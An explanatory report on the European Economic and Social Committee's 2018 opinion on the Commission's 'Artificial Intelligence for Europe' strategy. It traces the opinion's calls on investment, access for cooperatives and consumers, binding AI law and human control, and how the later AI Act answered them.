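# The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion on the Commission's 2018 "Artificial Intelligence for Europe"

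## What is this opinion, and what was it responding to?

On 25 April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its first strategy on artificial intelligence, a policy paper called "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" (COM(2018) 237, "the Communication"). The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of people from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups, adopted an opinion on it on 19 September 2018. The rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and takes it through the votes, was Giuseppe Guerini, an Italian leader of the cooperative movement. The Guerini opinion supported the strategy, urged the Commission to act quickly, and called for binding European rules on AI, almost six years before the EU adopted its AI Act.

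### The Committee and the force of its advice

The Rome Treaties of 1957 established the EESC. According to the European Parliament's *The European Economic and Social Committee* (2024), the founders wanted economic and social interest groups to take part in building the common market, and wanted the Commission and the Council of Ministers to hear from them. National governments nominate the members, and the Council appoints them for renewable five-year terms. The committee had 350 seats in 2018 and has had 329 since the United Kingdom left. In practice, a third go to employers, a third to employees, and the rest to farmers, retailers, liberal professions, consumers and others. The members sit in three corresponding groups, Employers (Group I), Workers (Group II), and Group III, which is called both Diversity Europe and Civil Society Organisations.

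Article 300 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union frees the Committee's members from "any mandatory instructions" and gives the Committee "advisory functions" (European Union, 2016). Article 304 of the same consolidated text sets out the procedure. In some fields, the Treaties require the other institutions to consult the Committee before they decide, and in all others they may consult it if they see fit. The Committee may also write an opinion without being asked. These own-initiative opinions make up about 15% of the 170 or so opinions and other advisory documents it delivers each year.

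Under Article 304, an institution that consults the Committee may set a deadline of at least a month. If the deadline passes with no opinion, the institution may proceed without one. The Committee forwards its opinion to Parliament, the Council and the Commission with a record of the proceedings. The article does not require them to follow the advice or reply to it.

The EESC has no veto, so it relies on persuasion and has some formal channels for it. Under a 2014 cooperation agreement, according to the European Parliament, parliamentary committees invite EESC rapporteurs to present substantial opinions at their hearings. In their *Protocol on cooperation*, the European Commission and the EESC call their cooperation "a privileged tool" for dialogue with representative associations and civil society.

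The Commission requested the Guerini opinion, though it almost certainly did not have to. The Communication set out plans rather than proposing a law, and the opinion's header cites only Article 304, with none of the articles that make consultation compulsory in areas such as industrial policy or research.

### The Commission's strategy

By spring 2018 the Commission was under some pressure to produce a plan. In October 2017 the European Council, made up of the national heads of state and government, had cited the need for "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI and invited the Commission to propose a European approach. On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway committed to working together on AI. The Commission published its Communication on 25 April.

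The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) defines AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by examining their surroundings and acting, partly on their own, to achieve specific goals. This broad definition covers both pure software, such as search engines, voice assistants and face recognition, and AI built into machines, such as drones and self-driving cars. The Commission also gives spam filters as an everyday example. The definition does not require a system to learn. The Commission mentions data only afterwards, noting that many AI technologies need it to improve their performance.

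The EESC pictured AI somewhat differently. In the general comments of its opinion, it described AI, without defining it, as algorithms that handle ever more data, with neural networks in smartphones already recognising faces and objects. It also contrasted machines that extract rules from data with newer ones that learn flexibly and adapt. The contrast is loose, since neural networks learn from data too, but it shows that the Committee was focused on systems that use large amounts of information, much of it about people.

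The Commission set itself three aims:

- **Capacity and uptake.** The EU should strengthen its technological and industrial base and get AI into use across the economy, in public administration as well as in companies. Research, innovation and better access to data belong here.
- **Socio-economic change.** Governments should modernise education and training, nurture talent, anticipate changes in the labour market, help people through job transitions and adapt social protection.
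- **An ethical and legal framework.** This was to rest on the Union's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission promised guidance on the existing product liability rules, a detailed analysis of new problems, and ethics guidelines, which it would develop with interested parties through a new forum, the European AI Alliance.

The Commission also intended to agree a coordinated plan with the member states by the end of 2018, so an opinion adopted in September could still reach officials while they were working on the plan.

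### Dates and votes

The Official Journal, the EU's gazette, published the opinion on 6 December 2018 in issue C 440, starting on page 51. According to the header of the Polish edition, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja dla Europy* (2018), the Commission referred the matter to the Committee on 12 July 2018. The section for the Single Market, Production and Consumption, one of six specialised sections that prepare opinions, adopted the text on 4 September. The full Committee adopted it on 19 September, at its 537th plenary session, by 199 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions.

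The section voted less than eight weeks after the referral, a period that included August, so drafting very likely began before the Commission's letter arrived. The entry in the EESC's *Opinions*, the Committee's own register, lists a decision by the Bureau, its steering body, dated 17 April 2018, eight days before the Commission published the strategy. The Committee evidently knew the strategy was coming and had planned for it.

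The lopsided vote doesn't necessarily show that employers and unions were both enthusiastic. The 202 members who voted held about 58% of the seats, and the header lists only totals, so we can't tell how the groups divided or who voted against. A margin of this size also looks normal for a text that the section has already settled. The EESC's other AI opinion that day, on the more contentious subject of jobs, passed by 183 votes to 1, also with 2 abstentions.

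### The two rapporteurs

Guerini's co-rapporteur was Gonçalo Lobo Xavier of Portugal. The EESC register assigns the opinion to an Italian from Group III and a Portuguese from Group I, the employers' group, and the EU's official directory, EU Whoiswho, also lists Lobo Xavier among the employers. He had sat on the Committee since October 2011, and according to his LinkedIn profile, *Gonçalo da Gama Lobo Xavier* (2025), he was its vice-president for communication from October 2015 to April 2018. In September 2018, the month of the vote, he became director general of APED, the association of Portuguese retail companies. He had previously been on the advisory board of the country's metalworking industry association, according to FFMS's *Gonçalo Lobo Xavier* (2024).

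Guerini's career was almost entirely in cooperatives, which are businesses owned and run by their members. He started at the bottom of a social cooperative in 1988, according to an OECD biography; *Giuseppe Guerini*, a profile by the International Cooperative Alliance, gives the year as 1998. From 2010 to June 2018 he was president of Federsolidarietà, the Italian federation of social cooperatives. In June 2016 he also became president of CECOP, the European confederation of cooperatives in industry and services, which according to the OECD biography represents some 50,000 companies with more than 1.3 million workers. He joined the EESC in 2010 and became spokesperson there for the social economy, meaning cooperatives, social enterprises, associations and similar bodies that exist for a social purpose or for their members. CECOP noted on his election that he had already been the Committee's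 rapporteur on the Social Business Initiative, a Commission programme for social enterprises.

Guerini was president of a cooperative confederation at the time, which very probably helps explain the opinion's list of who should have access to AI. The Commission wanted AI to reach every potential user and singled out smaller companies for attention. The EESC also asked for access for farmers, social enterprises, cooperatives, sole traders and consumer associations. But a rapporteur does not decide an opinion alone. An employers' representative shared the drafting, a section and a plenary approved the result, and a good part of Group III comes from organisations with the same interest. Four months later, in a position paper on AI, the EESC (2019) repeated nearly the same list as the view of the whole Committee. It is unclear whether another rapporteur would have omitted these groups.

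### Which file is which

The Guerini opinion's file number is INT/851, though some references wrongly give it as INT/845. The mistake is easy to make because the section that prepared the opinion, abbreviated "INT", also prepared the other AI opinion of 19 September, an own-initiative opinion on AI and work by the French trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier. Both appeared in the same issue of the Official Journal.

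The EESC register lists "Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)" under INT/851 and the opinion on jobs under INT/845. Two footnotes in the Guerini opinion also cite INT/845 as a separate work, with Salis-Madinier's name and the page on which it begins. An Italian copy of the Salis-Madinier opinion, EESC (2018), has INT/845 in its page header.

| | Guerini opinion | Salis-Madinier opinion |
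|---|---|---|
| File number | INT/851 | INT/845 |
| Subject | The Commission's AI strategy | AI and work |
| Origin | Request from the Commission | The Committee's own initiative |
| Rapporteur's group | Group III, with a co-rapporteur from Group I | Group II |
| Bureau decision | 17 April 2018 | 15 February 2018 |
| Plenary vote (for, against, abstaining) | 199, 1, 2 | 183, 1, 2 |
| Official Journal C 440 | page 51 | page 1 |

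### The verdict and the four fields of action

The Committee was generally favourable, and its reservations were more about the technology than about the Commission. According to the English summary of the EESC's *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, AI and automation have "enormous potential to improve European society" but also bring "significant challenges, risks and concerns". In point 2.4 of the full text, the EESC supported the Commission's initiative and added that the Commission had included many of the suggestions from the Committee's May 2017 own-initiative opinion on AI.

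The EESC had made this claim more boldly in a June 2018 press release, *The first stakeholders' summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which said that the strategy "mirrors, to a very large extent," the proposals of 2017. Both statements are the Committee's assessment of its own influence. The European Commission, after mentioning Parliament's recommendations on robotics, noted only that the EESC "has also issued an opinion on the topic" and gave the reference in a footnote. It therefore knew of the 2017 opinion, but in that passage it did not credit any particular idea to it. A resemblance would also be weak evidence of influence, because the European Council had asked for an approach that combined urgency with data protection, digital rights and ethical standards, and the Commission had more reason to listen to heads of government.

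The opinion repeatedly calls for speed. In its first paragraph, the EESC wanted the EU institutions to start work quickly and comprehensively on both developing and regulating AI. It pressed the Commission to act fast and decisively in point 2.4, and in point 2.10 it asked for rapid follow-up on both regulation and investment, arguing that quick technological change leaves little time to adapt. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Catelijne Muller, who chaired the Committee's study group on AI, had already called on Europeans in June to tackle the subject in the face of competition from the United States and China. But the Committee also wanted an in-depth analysis of the problems, in consultation with every relevant public and private party. Such an analysis would take time, and the paragraphs that call for speed contain no dates.

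In point 1.2 the EESC named four fields that an advanced European approach must cover:

1. public and private investment in research and development and in advanced digital infrastructure;
2. new legislation, or the adaptation of existing legislation;
3. knowledge and awareness of AI among citizens and consumers;
4. special training programmes for workers.

Much of this follows the Commission's scheme. Investment corresponds to the Commission's first aim and worker training to part of its second, but the Committee's four fields omit social protection, which the Commission had included in the second aim. The Committee also gives public knowledge its own heading. The Commission had treated education as preparation for economic change, mostly for present or future workers, while the Committee was also thinking of people who simply use AI devices and applications and need clear information to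 use them responsibly.

The larger difference is that the Committee made legislation the second of its four fields and left ethics for a later paragraph. The Commission had listed guidance, analysis and ethics guidelines under its third aim, but no new legislation.

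## What did it say about investment, and who should benefit?

The Committee backed the Commission's investment plans and asked the EU and its member states to coordinate their investment. It wanted AI to reach farmers, cooperatives, social enterprises and consumer associations as well as small firms. It proposed no sum of its own, and the figures in its points on investment come from the Commission's Communication.

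### The Commission's sums

The European Commission estimated that companies and governments in the EU had spent EUR 4-5 billion on AI research and development in 2017. The figure was rough because officials took the share of the Commission's own digital research budget that went to AI, around 13%, and assumed a similar share for governments and businesses.

From that base, the EU was to reach a total of at least EUR 20 billion over the three years from 2018 to 2020, and then more than EUR 20 billion a year over the following decade. The first target works out to about EUR 7 billion a year. Spending at the 2017 level would have come to EUR 12-15 billion over the same three years, so the target required another EUR 5-8 billion. The second target was nearly three times the annual rate of the first.

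The Commission controlled little of this money. It planned to put EUR 1.5 billion into AI from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014-2020, and expected this to trigger another EUR 2.5 billion through existing partnerships with industry, for example in robotics and big data. Together these came to EUR 4 billion, a fifth of the target. The rest depended on "similar investment efforts" by member states and other companies, which a Communication cannot oblige them to make.

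Europe also lagged behind North America and Asia in private investment in AI. The Commission cited McKinsey estimates for 2016 of EUR 2.4-3.2 billion in Europe, compared with EUR 12.1-18.6 billion in North America and EUR 6.5-9.7 billion in Asia.

### What the Committee wanted from the money

In point 1.4 the EESC agreed with the aim of strengthening Europe's industrial and technological capacity. It thought keeping up with other global players would take so much effort that the EU had to coordinate every funding instrument available at European and national level. In point 3.7 it named China and the United States as the competitors and asked public and private bodies to join forces so that the EU could lead. The EESC repeated in its January 2019 position paper that such coordination "is greatly needed".

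The opinion did not explain who should do the coordinating or how much governments should contribute. Its points on investment also did not mention the EUR 20 billion target, which is surprising because the target was the part of the strategy that most needed national money.

In point 3.4 the Committee asked for research funding to move quickly beyond the experimental phase and onto a structural footing. It also asked the Commission to encourage research centres in different countries to form a European network. The Commission had already promised to help such centres work together, so this second request was mostly for it to keep that promise. In point 3.5 the Committee asked for the same approach to AI funding in Horizon Europe, the research programme that would follow Horizon 2020. In point 3.8 it called for adequate investment in software, hardware and digital infrastructure, without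 which the EU could not play a credible part.

The Committee also wanted investors to build on Europe's strength in automation and robotics (point 3.9). There was a good case for this in 2018, when, according to the Commission, Europe produced more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots. The Commission also reported that the EU had set aside up to EUR 700 million for robotics research in 2014-2020, with EUR 2.1 billion to come from industry. Generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, drove the later surge in AI investment, and neither institution had singled it out.

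The Committee ends point 1.4 with the condition that the EU should not sacrifice its values and principles for global competitiveness. The Commission had treated values as a source of "a competitive edge", since data protection and similar rules build trust. The Committee accepted that values and competitiveness might conflict and put values first, though it gave no example of an investment the EU should refuse. Its 2019 position paper omits the condition from the passage on industry and comes closer to the Commission's view, suggesting that Europe could gain an advantage by promoting "responsible European AI systems" with their own certification and labels.

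### Access for farmers, cooperatives and consumers

The Commission promised particular help to smaller companies, companies outside the technology sector and public administrations. Its main tool was to be an "AI-on-demand platform", a single access point to knowledge, data, computing power, tools and algorithms. More than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs, centres that advise companies on technology, would help users access it. The Commission gave the example of a small firm that makes metal parts for cars and asks its regional hub for advice. Experts visit the factory, study the production process, propose an improvement and put it in place, and the EU pays part of the cost.

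The EESC's longer list, in point 1.5, covers every form of enterprise in the single market, and point 3.1 adds service companies and associations that represent older people. The Committee justified this breadth on economic grounds, arguing that Europe could meet global competition only if as many entities as possible had access to AI. On that reasoning, the whole economy loses when a farm or a care cooperative that could use AI cannot get it.

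The list made little formal difference for most of these groups. The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, from a 2003 Commission recommendation, covers any body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, so most cooperatives and social enterprises already qualified. Farming was already among the Commission's priority fields. Consumer associations and associations of older people were a more substantial addition, since many of them do not engage in economic activity.

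The Committee was probably worried that some organisations would be overlooked, since a hub that usually advises manufacturers may not know what a social cooperative needs. In point 3.2, the Committee asked the Commission to find suitable ways to involve and consult small firms, social economy networks and civil society organisations, in addition to building the platform. But it set no budget, quota or measure of success for any of this.

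### General funds presented as AI funds

The Committee took four sums from the Communication, and only two of them were for AI.

| Source of money | Amount | Reserved for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020, 2018-2020 | EUR 1.5 billion | Yes |
| Partnerships with industry | EUR 2.5 billion (expected) | Yes, counting robotics and big data |
| European Innovation Council pilot, 2018-2020 | EUR 2.7 billion | No |
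| VentureEU | EUR 2.1 billion | No |

The European Innovation Council (EIC) is an EU scheme that funds risky new technology. Point 3.3 of the opinion presents the EIC's EUR 2.7 billion pilot as support for AI-based innovation. The Communication describes the pilot more broadly, as support for "breakthrough market-creating innovation such as AI", with 1,000 projects and 3,000 feasibility awards. The Commission expected only that AI would be part of many of the projects.

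A later figure indicates roughly how far off the Committee's reading was. The European Commission's *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), a set of replies to the EU's auditors, puts the pilot's commitments to AI-based start-ups in 2019-2020 at just over EUR 105 million, in grants and equity. That is about 4% of EUR 2.7 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the figure leaves out 2018 and any AI work outside start-ups, but the true total would have to be many times higher for the Committee's description to be correct.

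The Committee was more careful with VentureEU, a programme that puts money into venture capital funds, which in turn invest in companies. Point 3.6 correctly gives its purpose as investment in innovative firms across Europe, and only the context suggests that the money was for AI. (The Polish edition also names the wrong partner, the European Fund for Strategic Investments in place of the European Investment Fund.)

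The four sums add up to EUR 8.8 billion, more than double the EUR 4 billion meant for AI. Even the funding for AI projects in the EIC pilot may not have been extra, since the Communication lists the pilot among the uses of the EUR 1.5 billion. The Committee never called the Commission's sums too small, perhaps partly because it read them so generously.

### The Committee of the Regions was less satisfied

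In February 2019, the EU's other advisory committee, the European Committee of the Regions, adopted its own opinion on the strategy, also titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2019). The committee is made up of local and regional politicians, and its rapporteur was Jan Trei, mayor of the Estonian municipality of Viimsi. It welcomed the strategy and, like the EESC, wanted the EU to coordinate its funding programmes better. But it doubted that the proposed amount would be enough to meet the challenges ahead and respond to other countries' efforts. It also regretted that the strategy was "not binding on the Member States", and called for "a real political and financial commitment at various levels".

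The Committee of the Regions was more critical than the EESC, which had asked governments to coordinate their funding. It pointed out that nothing obliged governments to provide any. It also complained that funding procedures were too slow to keep pace with the technology, and that many regions were under-represented in the network of hubs. Both committees argued for the groups they represent. The Committee of the Regions objected that the planned measures overlooked local and regional government, and the EESC had asked for a place for cooperatives and associations.

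### Did the EU reach the target?

The EU apparently passed the first target. Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments*, an article on a 2024 audit, reported that the EU had invested more than EUR 20 billion between 2018 and 2020. Estimates by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, support this. Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021), in *AI Watch*, put investment in 2019 at EUR 7.9-9 billion, up 39% on 2018, which implies around EUR 6 billion for 2018. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, estimated EUR 12.7-16 billion for 2020. Even the low estimates for the three years add up to about EUR 26 billion.

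But these researchers measured a wider range of spending than the Commission had in 2018. The Communication started from research and development and referred to increasing "this investment". The later estimates also include skills, data and equipment, product design and organisational changes. In the 2019 estimate, research and development made up only 10% of the total, or less than EUR 1 billion, compared with the Commission's EUR 4-5 billion for 2017. Research spending can hardly have fallen that much in two years, so the two methods must classify spending differently. The EU met its target on the broad measure, but we can't tell whether it did on the original one.

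The second target is even harder to check. Dalla Benetta and colleagues projected EUR 22.4 billion for 2025 if growth continued at a similar level. They seem to have assumed that investment would rise by a similar number of euros each year, because growth of 39% a year would have given about EUR 60 billion. The European Commission still makes investment figures public in its *AI Watch* dashboards, but it has not updated the data since 2020. By 2024 the Commission had given up on the target, conceding to the auditors that it "can no longer serve as a benchmark" after the surge in generative AI.

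Europe reached the EUR 20 billion target, but its investment fell further behind that of the United States. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported in 2024 that the gap had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over EUR 10 billion. The Committee wanted Europe to keep up with its rivals, so this was a worse result than missing the target would have been.

The auditors found that the Commission's targets were vague and outdated, and that its coordination with member states had "limited effects". It had never been clear how much each country should contribute. They also found that the Commission had increased EU spending on AI research without significantly boosting private co-financing. The Communication had stated without conditions that EU money "will trigger" the extra EUR 2.5 billion. In point 3.5, the EESC had said the money would come only if the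 partnerships took up the approach quickly.

The EU planned to spend EUR 1 billion a year on AI after 2020, but how much it actually spent is disputed. Science Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reported an underspend of EUR 600 million. The European Commission replied that it had mobilised more than EUR 3 billion in 2021-2022 alone. The two sides were probably not counting the same things, because the Commission's figure covers calls for proposals across two programmes, and under its newer method it looks for uses of AI in every part of Horizon Europe.

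The auditors wanted the Commission to agree national investment targets with the member states, and the Committee of the Regions had found something similar lacking in 2019. The Commission refused, arguing that national targets would fragment the effort and lead countries to duplicate each other's work in popular fields, whereas pooled money could pay for large projects such as supercomputers. The EESC had made much the same argument for pooling in 2018. It is a reasonable argument about how to spend money, but it doesn't answer the auditors' complaint, which was about who has to supply it.

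The AI-on-demand platform was also slow to start. By 2024 it offered more than 193,000 AI "assets" to researchers and other users, according to the Commission. But six years after the Communication had promised a single access point for everybody, the auditors still recommended one through which small firms could reach EU-funded AI facilities. The Commission accepted the recommendation and proposed that the Digital Innovation Hubs fill this role.

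### Newer plans and newer demands

In January 2024 the Commission presented a package that it expected to generate close to EUR 4 billion of investment in generative AI by 2027. More than half, EUR 2.1 billion, was for "AI Factories", which build on publicly funded supercomputers. The EESC had requested this kind of spending on hardware and infrastructure in point 3.8, but the Commission's stated reason was the arrival of generative AI. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants “more investment” in AI*, the member states' ambassadors largely endorsed the auditors' recommendations in October 2024 but thought the necessary increase could come from the existing long-term budget.

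In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a far larger plan, InvestAI, in Paris. It was to mobilise EUR 200 billion, including EUR 20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. As in 2018, most of the money was to come from companies.

The EESC has since become more worried about Europe falling behind. In an opinion on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, it asked for investment in secure connectivity, resilient infrastructure and supply chains. The Committee's *EESC calls for strategic investment in AI infrastructure and policy updates* warns that Europe risks falling sales, job losses and stagnation if it neither develops nor uses such models. The Committee still insisted on European values, but it also wanted the EU to adjust the AI Act if the law proved to stifle European companies or drive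 investors away, which the 2018 proviso had not addressed.

On 21 January 2026 the Committee endorsed the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, a plan to bring AI into everyday use in business and public services, particularly in smaller and fast-growing companies. The Committee called for faster and more practical deployment, with trust and inclusive governance, according to CADE's *EESC supports Commission’s Apply AI Strategy to accelerate AI use in Europe* (2026).

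## What did it ask for on ethics, law and human control?

The Committee asked for ethics guidelines and a binding European law on AI, to be developed at the same time. The Commission had promised only to monitor developments and revise existing rules if necessary. The EU adopted a binding law in 2024, but some of the Committee's more specific requests remain only partly met. The opinion does not mention by name "human in command", the principle for which the Committee is best known in AI policy.

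### Guidelines and a binding framework

In point 1.6 the EESC asked the Commission and the member states to write the ethics guidelines together and to involve all the relevant public and private parties. This was close to what the Commission already planned. The EESC went further in the same point by asking for binding law. In the English key points, it called for a "clear, harmonised and mandatory legal framework" at European level to regulate AI and update the existing rules that AI affects. "Harmonised" means that the same rules would apply in every member state, and "mandatory" means that companies would have to follow them, whereas they can ignore guidelines without penalty.

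In point 2.7, the Committee added that the framework must respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU Treaties, and must contain precise provisions on the dangers of machine learning. It listed opaque markets, weak competition, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, and threats to cybersecurity and product safety. Apart from discrimination, these are mostly concerns for market and product regulators. The Committee's 2017 opinion on AI covered a wider range of subjects, including warfare and superintelligence.

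The Committee singled out one practice for especially strict safeguards, the automatic collection of data by AI systems while people use their computers and other devices. It did not define which systems the law should cover, classify uses by risk, or propose penalties.

The Commission was already considering legal questions. Its coordinated plan with the member states was also meant to "address legal and ethical considerations", according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2018)237* (2018). Commission staff had published a working document on liability alongside the strategy, and the Committee praised its case studies and its list of EU laws that needed closer study. But the Committee had already decided that the law had to change, which the Commission was still examining.

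### Liability, consumer law and personal data

The Committee wanted the EU to give particular attention to producer liability and consumer protection when it updated existing law. The product liability rules, which dated from 1985, made producers pay for damage caused by defective products even if the victim could not show negligence. They were poorly suited to AI because it was unclear whether software counted as a product, and a victim still had to prove a defect in a system that might have changed since it was sold.

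In point 4.6 the Committee listed other areas of consumer law that might need changes, including online advertising, unfair contract terms, sales guarantees, insurance and price labelling. It proposed no amendments but offered three times to help the EU institutions with the review, so it seems to have cared at least as much about taking part as about any particular result.

On personal data, the Committee thought the hardest task for European regulators would be to set up transparent and regulated access to end users' data. It supported the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since May 2018, and wanted the EU to keep updating it as AI developed. In point 4.5, it asked that organisations obtain personal data lawfully and use it only for transparent purposes that the user had knowingly agreed to in advance.

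Read literally, that is stricter than the GDPR, which also allows personal data to be used without consent on other grounds, such as when a company needs it to carry out a contract or meet a legal duty. The Committee had endorsed the GDPR two paragraphs earlier, so it probably did not mean to rule out those other grounds.

### Audits and public authorities

On enforcement, the Committee wanted public authorities or independent bodies to audit algorithms, and companies to set up effective controls over how their AI uses data (point 5.8). It also wanted market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and lawful, to have the expertise and powers to protect fair competition, consumers and workers.

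The audit proposal probably originated outside the Committee. *Automated decision making and artificial intelligence* (2018), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks for the same two things, audits by "independent third parties or specific public bodies" and effective mechanisms within companies for auditing their AI's use of data. Consumer organisations have members in the Committee's Group III, so the idea could easily have reached the Committee through them. The Committee did not say what an audit should examine, who should pay for it, or whether it should take place before or after a system went into use.

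The Committee treated public authorities separately because they exercise power over people who usually cannot go elsewhere. In point 5.6 it gave three examples of decisions an authority might leave to software: choosing a contractor in a public tender, managing a waiting list for a service, and recruiting staff. Somebody who loses out can ordinarily ask the authority for its reasons and challenge them. If a program ranked the candidates, the authority may be unable to explain the result, and the official, the authority and the software supplier can each blame another. The Committee wanted the law to settle who is responsible and to keep the administration fully accountable to citizens.

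The Committee also saw a conflict between openness and privacy (point 5.5). For example, an authority that publishes how it ranked a hospital waiting list could reveal facts about patients' health. The Committee asked for clear rules to reconcile the two, but did not propose any. It also did not ask for a right to an explanation or to a decision by a human being. It went further in a 2021 opinion, linking citizens' trust to explicable algorithms and to "the possibility of challenging any decision affecting their lives".

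### Where human in command comes from

The human-in-command principle comes from the EESC's 2017 opinion on AI (INT/806), by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' group. When it announced that opinion, the EESC said Europe needed this approach. It defined the approach as one in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times", and repeated this wording in its January 2019 position paper. In June 2018 it said that people should decide whether, when and how to use AI.

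*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), which reviews EU policy papers on AI, says the 2017 opinion can be seen as one of the "inflection points" in the EU's view of itself as a leader in ethical AI. That claim would be hard to prove, but the Guerini opinion's passages on human control could not support a similar claim about that opinion.

The Guerini opinion comes closest to asking for human in command in point 4.2, where the Committee wanted the EU to steer innovation so that people remain at the centre, and to pursue competitiveness without forgetting ethical, social and human concerns. Neither the Polish edition nor the English key points mention human in command itself. Keeping people at the centre is about whose interests AI serves, while human in command is about who makes the decisions. For example, a hospital could use a system that serves its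 patients well but that no doctor can overrule. The European Commission had also used the softer phrase, in a footnote on AI research that promised "putting the human at the centre".

The position paper probably accounts for some of the confusion. It has the same title as the Guerini opinion, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", and begins with almost the same sentence about AI's enormous potential. The human-in-command principle appears two paragraphs later. But the paper draws on five opinions, and this principle came from Muller's. The paper's rejection of legal personality for robots, an idea Parliament had raised in 2017, also came from Muller's opinion. The Committee feared that makers and users would have less reason to prevent damage if the robot itself could be liable for it. The Guerini opinion does not discuss legal personality for robots.

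In *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), an opinion by Franca Salis-Madinier, the EESC again insisted on human control over machines. Its footnotes on this point cite the 2017 opinion and the Salis-Madinier opinion of September 2018, but not the Guerini opinion.

### Support and caution in 2019

The European Committee of the Regions (2019) also thought EU legislation was urgently needed, but Parliament was more hesitant. In February 2019, Parliament adopted a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics, drafted by the British Conservative Ashley Fox. According to the summary on Parltrack, a site that follows Parliament's files, the resolution urged caution about any comprehensive AI law. Parliament preferred rules for individual sectors and a review of existing law.

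There is a decent argument for that position, since the dangers of AI in a surgical robot have little in common with those in a credit check, and a law that covers both may be too vague to help or too strict for harmless uses. But many of the risks the Guerini opinion lists, especially discrimination, occur in every sector. Relying on sectoral rules would mean writing similar provisions many times, with gaps in any sector that had none.

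By May 2019 the Committee sounded more like Parliament. EESC's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), file number INT/877, responded to the plan the Commission had agreed with the member states. The rapporteur was Tellervo Kylä-Harakka-Ruonala, a Finnish member of the Employers' group. The Committee now wanted a framework that would encourage innovation and avoid "overly detailed rules and requirements". It warned that there were "no one-size-fits-all solutions" and invited the Commission to look for rules that might hinder trustworthy AI. Above all, it wanted organisations to make the principles of trustworthy AI part of their culture.

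The two opinions do not strictly contradict each other, since a law can be mandatory without being very detailed. In 2019 the EESC also asked the Commission to finish its evaluation of safety and liability law, and it endorsed "human in command" by name. But it did not repeat the call for a mandatory framework, and its emphasis had moved from the dangers of AI to the dangers of regulating it badly. The vote was 210 to 2 with 1 abstention, as lopsided as the vote on the Guerini opinion. Members were evidently willing to approve quite different emphases within eight months, so it is risky to treat either text as the Committee's settled view of regulation.

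### From guidelines to the AI Act

A group of 52 experts from academia, civil society and industry finished the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019). This largely met the Committee's first request, although the Commission chose the experts and the member states were not co-authors. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements. The guidelines list human in command as one form of oversight, meaning the ability to oversee a system's overall activity and to decide when and how to use it. Muller was a member of the group, so a link with the Committee's work is plausible here, though with her 2017 opinion rather than Guerini's.

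The guidelines were voluntary, and the Committee soon proposed a firmer measure. An independent body would certify AI products after testing them for resilience, safety and bias, according to CDE Almería's *The EESC proposes a certification for artificial intelligence products*.

The Commission changed course in 2019. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation that July, before she took office as Commission president, and a White Paper of February 2020 set out possible mandatory requirements for high-risk uses. In its opinion on the White Paper, the EESC urged the Commission to examine more closely how AI affects all fundamental rights, including the right to a fair trial and to fair and open elections. These concerns were broader than the mostly commercial dangers it had listed in 2018. The Parliament elected in 2019 asked for binding rules in October 2020. The Commission proposed the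 AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024.

The AI Act met the Committee's central demand. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and it carries heavy fines. But several bodies, including the Committee, had asked for such a law by the time the Commission proposed it, so the fact that the Act came after the opinion is only weak evidence that the opinion influenced it.

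The Act bans a few practices and imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must check their data for bias and make the systems accurate, robust and secure, which addresses several of the dangers in point 2.7. The Act does not deal with weak competition, which the EU addressed mainly through a separate law, the Digital Markets Act of 2022, that restrains the largest online platforms.

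The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the other rules, including those for most high-risk uses, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in those products.

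### Human oversight in the Act

Article 14 of the Act comes close to the Committee's "human in command" principle, but only for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and decide not to use it in a particular case. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Committee wanted people to keep control over machines at all times, and did not limit this to a list of uses. Its principle also covered whether to introduce AI at all, which the Act mostly leaves to the organisation.

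It is also uncertain how much a human overseer can achieve. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites research on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and on "moral crumple zones", where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The Guerini opinion avoided this problem in one respect, because the Committee wanted the administration as a whole to answer to citizens and did not mention the individual official.

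### The more specific requests

The Act treats the three public decisions in point 5.6 differently. It lists recruitment as a high-risk use, in public bodies as well as companies, but does not list choosing a contractor. It also covers software used to assess eligibility for essential public services or to rank emergency patients, but it less clearly covers waiting lists for routine surgery.

For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts, and gives people the right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Both rules improve accountability, and the right to an explanation goes further than anything in the Guerini opinion. But the EU has met the request only in part, because national law still governs who is legally responsible when an authority makes a bad decision with the help of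 AI.

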